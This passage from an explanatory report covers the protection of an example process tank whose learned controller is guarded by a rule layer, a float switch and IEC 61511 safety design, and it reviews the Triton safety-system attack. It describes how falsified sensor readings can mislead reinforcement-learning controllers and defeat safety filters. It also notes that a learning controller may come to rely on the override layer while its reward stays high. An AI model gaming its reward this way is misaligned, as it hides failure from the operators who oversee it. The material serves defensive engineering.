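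Two of their results limit what can be guaranteed for the example tank. First, a system can be attack-robust only if the plant settles by itself after a disturbance, as a warm room does when the heater goes off. The tank's level instead accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, so an undetected error can keep growing. Second, if engineers set the alarm threshold high enough to rule out false alarms, the calculated error bound is at least as large under attack as in normal operation, and usually larger. Designers who want the guarantee to hold under attack may therefore have to accept some false alarms.

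The corrected running balance from the earlier analysis of hidden errors can still slow the intruder. If the rule layer acts on the calculated level instead of the reported one, the intruder can shift the calculated level by only 0.5 mm a minute, so a 50 mm error takes 100 minutes. With no correction, the intruder can't shift the calculated level, but errors from the flow meters build up. Stafström and colleagues propose choosing the size of the correction to balance these two risks.

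They also consider allowing for a larger error, e. On the example tank, setting e to 300 mm lowers the limit to 772 mm, which would stop every normal fill before it reached 800 mm.

Adding sensors helps only if enough of them remain uncompromised. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that several states may fit the same misleading measurements. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one reading 1,050 mm and the other 60 mm, and the layer can't tell which is false. Closing the inlet could empty the tank within three minutes, and opening it could cause a flood within ten. With three sensors and only one under attack, the middle reading is always safe to use because it is either true or between two true readings.

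*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives a general version of this condition, which depends on the plant's dynamics and the number of attacked sensors. In tests reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. This result doesn't contradict the two-sensor tank case, because a drone's sensors measure several related quantities.

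### Attacks on simulated controllers

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested reinforcement-learning controllers without a safety layer on simulated grids. The attacker could read the controller's inputs and query it to see how it responded, but didn't know its internal parameters. In the voltage task, changing the reported demand and renewable generation by at most 5 per cent pushed power flows outside the safe range by over three times as much as it did with a conventional model-based controller. A controller that switched power lines was also vulnerable.

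Chen and colleagues describe this attacker as having minimal information, but being able to query the controller is still substantial access. A plant can deny that access by keeping the controller off any network that outsiders can reach. The lesson about small errors applies even without an attacker, since a badly calibrated meter could also be 5 per cent off.

An attack doesn't always lower the controller's reward, so an operator who relies on a falling reward as a warning might miss it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites studies in which false observations led to safety violations while the controller continued to earn its usual reward. On a distillation column, the product could stay good and steam use low until the column exceeds a limit.

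There is less evidence on controllers with a safety layer. Stafström and colleagues show in simulation that a sensor attack can deactivate a safety filter when the error under attack exceeds the margin. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) pairs a detector with a shield that takes over when the detector finds an attack, and stresses that the shield must also work against attacks the detector wasn't trained on. Its experiments used simulated robots.

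No one appears to have published an experiment that attacks the same reinforcement-learning process controller with and without a rule layer, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The closest comparison in a process plant is the simulated water system of Homaei and colleagues, where limit violations were about four times as common without the safety margins, but that controller doesn't learn its commands from rewards.

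Designers can also prepare the controller itself for bad data. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Voltage Control under Cyber-Induced Uncertainty* (2023) represents false data injection as a random difference between the true state and the controller's observation. Modeling the attack this way may make a controller less sensitive to any single reading. However, an intruder chooses errors deliberately and can, for example, understate a tank's level every minute until the tank overflows.

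### Can a confined controller be tested?

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that a learned controller could be acceptable even in a nuclear plant if engineers confine it to limited inputs and outputs. Nuclear risk analysis covers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Bye argues that confinement and testing can settle the first two questions, while backup safety systems deal with the third. The safety claim then depends mainly on conventional equipment rather than the learned controller. Bye gives the example of a machine-learning agent that controls a tank level in the chemical industry.

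Confinement can make it possible to test every input to the example tank's controller. If the controller receives only the level in whole millimetres and the valve position, it has 1,101 × 2 = 2,202 possible inputs, and an engineer can test them all in an afternoon. If it also receives the last 30 readings, there are about 10⁹¹ combinations, and nobody can test more than a tiny sample. Bye puts the failure rates required for nuclear control at around one in a million. Showing that by random testing would take about three million tests without a failure.

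Limiting the controller's outputs also helps. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compares controllers for a chemical batch process. A controller that acted on the process directly broke limits in 1.54 per cent of states, while those that could only adjust an established operating recipe broke none in 50 test batches. With that number of batches, the true share with a violation could still be almost 6 per cent.

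Testing all 2,202 inputs proves how the controller responds to a reading of 700 mm, but not that the reading is correct. Confinement can also fail if an intruder can replace the tested policy through a remote update. Bye asks what criteria would establish that a system is confined and free of hidden links, and concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight.

Idaho National Laboratory has worked on a related problem, which is how to tell when a model has left the conditions it was trained for. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, describe a method called DARE that checks each prediction against the training data. It calculates

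score = accuracy in training × average closeness to nearby training examples

and rejects a prediction whose score is too low, so that a conventional function can take over. Both factors run from 0 to 1.

DARE was tested on a digital twin of a simulated reactor that was losing coolant flow. From the flow and one coolant temperature, the twin estimated the peak temperature inside the fuel, which operators use to decide how to act but sensors can't easily measure. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 °C. On 510,000 estimates under conditions similar to the training data, about 16 per cent were wrong. DARE rejected all of these, along with 10.8 per cent of the correct ones. On colder runs, it rejected 46 per cent of the correct estimates.

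The perfect score depends on cautious settings. When the researchers tuned DARE to perform best on the training data, it accepted about 500 wrong estimates in the later test. They also simulated a temperature sensor that drifted by 0.1 °C a second, and DARE rejected every estimate that the drift made wrong.

Drift eventually moves a reading away from the training data, but an intruder can choose a false value well within that data. A steady 700 mm on the example tank resembles thousands of normal readings, so a check like DARE would accept it even if the water were at 1,050 mm. The Idaho tests did not include deliberately falsified data, and the model tested was not a reinforcement-learning controller. DARE is better suited to detecting unintentional mismatches between the model and the plant.

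### What frequent overrides can hide

Engineers may object that a rule layer makes control worse if it intervenes often, and that it can hide a controller that has stopped working. Both can happen on the example tank. Suppose the learned controller fails and outputs "open" every minute. When the level reaches the 922 mm limit, the rule layer closes the inlet for a minute and the level falls by 22.2 mm. The layer then lets the next "open" through, and four minutes later the water is back at the limit.

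The tank neither floods nor runs dry, and the downstream process gets its water. But the valve now closes 288 times a day instead of about 21, which will wear it out sooner. An operator who looks only at the level may conclude that the controller is working well, although the rule layer is preventing a flood every five minutes.

The remedy is to treat overrides as feedback. A controller trained to keep the level between 500 and 800 mm should never reach 922 mm in a normal fill, since that would require leaving the inlet open for 22 minutes too long. The first override should therefore raise an alarm, and a second within the hour could return the tank to its old rule. If the controller continues to learn in service, the designer should also reduce its reward for each override. Otherwise it may learn to rely on the layer, because a blocked command does not reduce its reward.

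That return to the old rule needs its own analysis. Mascherona and colleagues applied STPA to handovers between an AI controller and a person in a nuclear plant. The unsafe actions they identified include the AI requesting help too late and the person taking over without understanding the state of the plant. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods led to a rapid rise in power within about 40 seconds. On the tank, an incomplete handover could leave the learned controller and the old rule both sending commands to the inlet, so the PLC should confirm which one has control.

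The override count is also unreliable if an intruder falsifies the level reading. An intruder who overstates the level can cause overrides at will and force the handover. One who understates it can flood the tank without causing any overrides, so someone should compare the reported level with the sight glass before taking a low count as a sign of health.

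## What can an independent safety system still prevent?

A rule layer that shares the controller's level sensor fails along with it, but the example tank's float switch touches the water itself. In the attack that overflows the tank in an hour by under-reporting each rise, the true level starts at 767 mm and climbs 5.6 mm a minute. It reaches the switch after

(1,000 − 767) ÷ 5.56 = about 42 minutes

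and the switch closes the inlet. The screen then shows 790 mm, the PLC is still holding the inlet open and the learned detector has raised no alarm. The switch takes no data from any of them, so the false readings have no effect on it.

The trip also exposes the attack, because the water can't be at 790 mm and touching the float. But an operator who trusts the screen may take it for a nuisance trip and bypass the switch, in which case the tank overflows 18 minutes later.

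### Specifying the float switch

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, which includes chemicals, oil and gas, paper and non-nuclear power. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of its first part, which a newer edition replaced in 2016. Designers have to specify each protective function before they design the equipment. For the float switch, the main entries would be:

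- Hazard: the level rises above 1,100 mm.
- Limit: the switch acts at 1,000 mm.
- Safe state: the inlet is closed.
- Response time: the inlet closes within 3.6 minutes.
- Required probability of working: 99.5 per cent.

The fastest possible rise in water level determines the response time. If the downstream process has stopped drawing water, the last 100 mm fill at 27.8 mm a minute. The *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), from the safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes the newer edition's version of this rule, which requires the process to reach its safe state within the "process safety time", roughly the time between the original failure and the harmful event.

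Kenexis also quotes a requirement that the safe state be stable, but a closed inlet is stable only while nobody draws water. With the normal draw, the tank runs dry 45 minutes after the trip. The 2003 edition normally requires the system to stay in its safe state until someone resets it, so an operator has that long to find the cause and restore the supply. Without that rule, the PLC could reopen the inlet as soon as the level dropped below the float, and the water could stay near 1,000 mm for days without anyone investigating.

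Designers also have to list safe states that become dangerous together, such as several units venting into one flare at the same time.

The required probability depends on how often the plant will need the switch. Suppose ordinary control faults would flood the tank once in five years, and the owner will accept one flood in 1,000 years. The switch must reduce the risk by a factor of 200, so it may fail on at most one demand in 200. The standard groups such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers reductions of 10 to 100 times, SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000 and SIL 3 covers 1,000 to 10,000, so the float switch needs SIL 2. SIL 4 is rare in process plants.

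Regular tests keep it there. If the switch sticks unnoticed about once in 50 years and a technician tests it every six months, then

average chance of failure = (1/50) × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1 in 200

An intruder who can falsify the level reading but can't reach the switch faces the same odds. Attacking just before a test, when the switch has had the most time to stick, improves them only to about 1 in 100. But if the intruder can disable the switch, the calculation no longer applies.

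The standard credits the ordinary control system with much less risk reduction. Unless designers build that system to the standard too, they must assume it reduces risk by less than a factor of ten. The same limit would apply to a learned detector that runs on the same equipment, whatever its score on test data.

### Independence, part by part

The 2003 edition requires the control system to be "separate and independent" enough not to compromise the safety system, which leaves room for judgement. The table applies that edition's rules to the parts of the example tank's protection.

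| Part | What the 2003 edition asks for | How the tank could lose its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A risk analysis before control and safety share a device whose failure would create the need for a trip | The safety function uses the PLC's level sensor |
| Logic | Separation from the control system, or safety-grade treatment of everything that could interfere | The trip rule is a few extra lines in the PLC's program |
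| Actuator | The same analysis as for a shared sensor | The PLC and the switch close the same valve |
| Power | Backup power and a warning of power loss, for parts that don't fail to the safe state | The valve needs power to close, and one breaker feeds it and the PLC |
| Network | A communication failure must not stop the process reaching its safe state | The close signal travels over the plant network |
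| Engineering workstation | Access security, and possibly disconnection during normal operation | One laptop programs both systems |
| Maintenance staff | Locks or passwords on bypasses, and a way to alert the operator to each one | One technician calibrates both instruments against the same faulty gauge |

These rules mainly address faults and mistakes. The standard's example of a shared cause is material that plugs both the relief valves and the safety sensors. An intruder could create another shared cause by stealing the one password that opens both systems. The 2016 edition added cybersecurity requirements.

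The standard normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final equipment without going through the safety logic. This control also protects against a compromised logic controller. On the tank, a button that cuts power to a spring-closed inlet valve would still work if someone had reprogrammed everything upstream of the valve.

### Three ways to lose the tank's protection

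Suppose the owner removes the float switch to save on testing and programs a separate safety controller to close the inlet when the level sensor reads 1,000 mm. Even if the controller has its own power supply and a locked cabinet, it will not prevent the overflow, because the false reading is only about 800 mm when the tank overflows after 60 minutes.

The tank's original design already allows the second failure, because the float switch and the PLC close the same valve. If that valve sticks open, the switch trips correctly after 42 minutes, but the water keeps rising. The standard specifically warns about shared parts whose failure both creates the need for the safety function and disables it.

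A second valve that only the float switch operates would remove the problem, but it would stand open for months and could stick too. If it sticks as often as the switch does, a technician has to test both every three months instead of every six to keep the combined chance of failure at 1 in 200. The two valves should also differ enough that the same grit can't jam both.

In the third failure, an intruder makes the tank's reported level too high while the tank drains, and the pump runs dry. The float switch works but doesn't help, because the inlet is already closed.

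An independent low-level switch at 100 mm could stop the pump four and a half minutes before the tank empties. That would save the pump, but the downstream process would still lose its water (L-2). If the low switch opened the inlet instead, it could keep the water flowing, but it could also cause a flood if it stuck on, so the high switch would need priority over it.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

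In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton, also known as Trisis or HatMan. The malware targeted one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the intruders moved from the office network through the plant's operational network to the safety system. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports FireEye's finding that they had gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation. From there they could reprogram the controllers.

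The plant tripped because the malware had bugs. The controllers have redundant processors that check each other's program code. When a check failed, several controllers went into their fail-safe state and shut the process down, although no temperature or pressure had passed a limit.

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and that it caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. No court has tested these claims, which come from an indictment. The FBI likewise attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

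The first shutdown, in June, did not expose the intruders. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the manufacturer examined the controller and found nothing wrong, and the plant restarted. (In the podcast's account, engineers shut the plant down after an alert, whereas the indictment describes an automatic shutdown.) On the evening of 4 August, six controllers tripped, and investigators looking into those trips found the malware.

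An STPA table could include the restart as an unsafe control action: "The engineer restarts the plant when the safety controllers are running an altered program." A matching requirement would forbid restarting after an unexplained safety trip until someone has compared the controllers' programs with protected copies. Ordinary fault-finding can miss an altered program because the controller may behave normally until the plant needs it.

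ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, notes that a weakened safety system doesn't make a healthy process misbehave. Physical harm also requires the process to be in a dangerous state, which the intruder might cause with a second attack. Plant staff who find the first intrusion in time can therefore still prevent the harm.

Triton is strong evidence that having its own controllers does not put a safety system out of attackers' reach. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) lists a misconfigured firewall, overlooked antivirus alarms and a physical key on the controllers left in the programming position among the conditions that helped the intruders. The controllers' redundancy helped the defenders only because the intruders made a mistake. Redundant processors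 guard against the failure of one processor, but an attack without that mistake could have given them all the same altered program.

Although Triton involved no machine learning, the overlooked alarms also matter for learned detectors. A network detector might have flagged the remote connection to the workstation, but it would also have added another alarm at a plant where staff had already missed some.

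The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, never connecting their workstations to any other network, auditing the keys and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. ICS-CERT acknowledges that full isolation may be impossible where other software needs live safety data. In such cases, the FBI suggests a one-way gateway, which lets data out but not in. A learned detector that uses safety readings would be one such case.

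*Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports that designs that separate control and safety are in decline because owners want cheaper shared platforms and easier data transfer. It outlines the resulting attack path, which runs from remote access to the control network, through the shared engineering workstation, to the safety logic. On the tank, a mechanical float wired straight to a valve has no program for an attacker to alter. A plant with hundreds of protective functions may need programmable controllers, but it can keep a few simple devices for the worst hazards.

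### What stays within the limits

Even an untouched safety system acts only when a measured value passes its limit. Several losses can occur before that, or without it.

An independent safety system does not prevent wear that occurs below its trip limit. The example pump is due for maintenance when its vibration reaches 7.1 mm/s. If a separate switch stops it at 11 mm/s and vibration rises by 0.1 mm/s a week, the pump can run for 39 weeks past its maintenance limit before the switch trips. The switch may then save the motor, but the bearing is already ruined, and if the standby pump is in the workshop, the downstream process has no water. Similarly, a limit on maximum speed would not stop a chiller from running at a critical speed within its normal range.

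A plant can also make a bad product at safe temperatures and pressures. Delayed messages in a mixing process, for example, could ruin a batch of medicine without making any vessel overflow. The equivalent of the sight glass here is a laboratory test of a sample before the batch leaves the plant.

On a power grid, every line can be within its limit while the grid as a whole is one fault away from a blackout. For example, two parallel lines might each have a limit of 100 MW and carry 60 MW, so neither line's protection relay trips. If lightning takes out one line, the other has to carry all 120 MW and trips as well. Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one line, but false readings of 45 MW per line would hide a shortfall, because one line could carry the combined 90 MW. Power swings between generators can also grow for some time before any single reading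 passes a limit.

Sometimes values that are normal individually are dangerous in combination, such as catalyst in a reactor while no cooling water flows through its condenser. Designers can write fixed rules for the combinations they anticipate, but a learned detector may flag others, which is a good reason to use one in an advisory role. Many of these losses also develop slowly enough for people to check the detector's alarms.

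Finally, a safety system can't prevent a loss when its own trip is the loss, as with the reactor shutdown in the Korean condensate study. Each time an intruder raises the tank's level to 1,000 mm, the float switch prevents a flood but also cuts off the inflow.

### Should the final barrier use machine learning?

A designer might want to replace the float switch with a model, perhaps because the model could act earlier or recognise more kinds of danger. The main objection is that nobody knows how to show that the model works well enough. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems is an open question. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, explains in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that deep-learning systems are too complex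 to describe completely, which makes them hard to evaluate fully.

An engineer needs about 600 realistic tests without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model fails on fewer than one in 200 demands. The engineer would have to repeat those tests after retraining. By contrast, a float switch has a few known ways to fail, and a technician can check it by lifting the float.

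A model would also weaken the barrier's independence. To do better than a float, it would need readings from many sensors, most of which already pass through the control network. Its updates would need the kind of route into the safety system that the Triton attackers used.

Current standards discourage artificial intelligence (AI) in safety systems but don't ban it. Kenexis' *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming* traces the objection to a 1996 American standard and reports that the latest IEC 61511 still rules out AI in general-purpose controllers that engineers configure for safety. In the 2003 edition, this rule applies to SIL 2 controllers that a plant selects based on past use, so it covers only one route to approval. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, does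 not recommend AI above SIL 1.

A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, takes a more open position. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises it as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The example tank uses the second arrangement, which is much easier to justify. CISA's guidance is firmest about keeping large language models out of safety decisions.

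There is a better case for using machine learning to diagnose faults in the safety equipment. Suppose the tank's second valve takes four, six and then nine seconds to close in three successive tests. The valve may be starting to stick, but closing time may also vary with water pressure and temperature. A technician could spot the trend without a model, but a model could separate these effects from sticking. The model can receive the data through a one-way gateway, so it needs no command path to the valve.

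Under the 2003 edition, a diagnostic alarm that only prompts the operator to call maintenance may sit in the ordinary control system, provided that the plant tests it and controls changes to it. If the plant relies on the operator to make the process safe in response to the alarm, the alarm counts as part of the safety system and has to be independent. A learned diagnosis fits the maintenance role far more easily.

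It should also be allowed to bring a test forward but never to postpone one. If a planner relies on a mistaken or falsified "healthy" result and tests the switch and second valve once a year instead of every three months, the chance that one of them fails when needed rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50.
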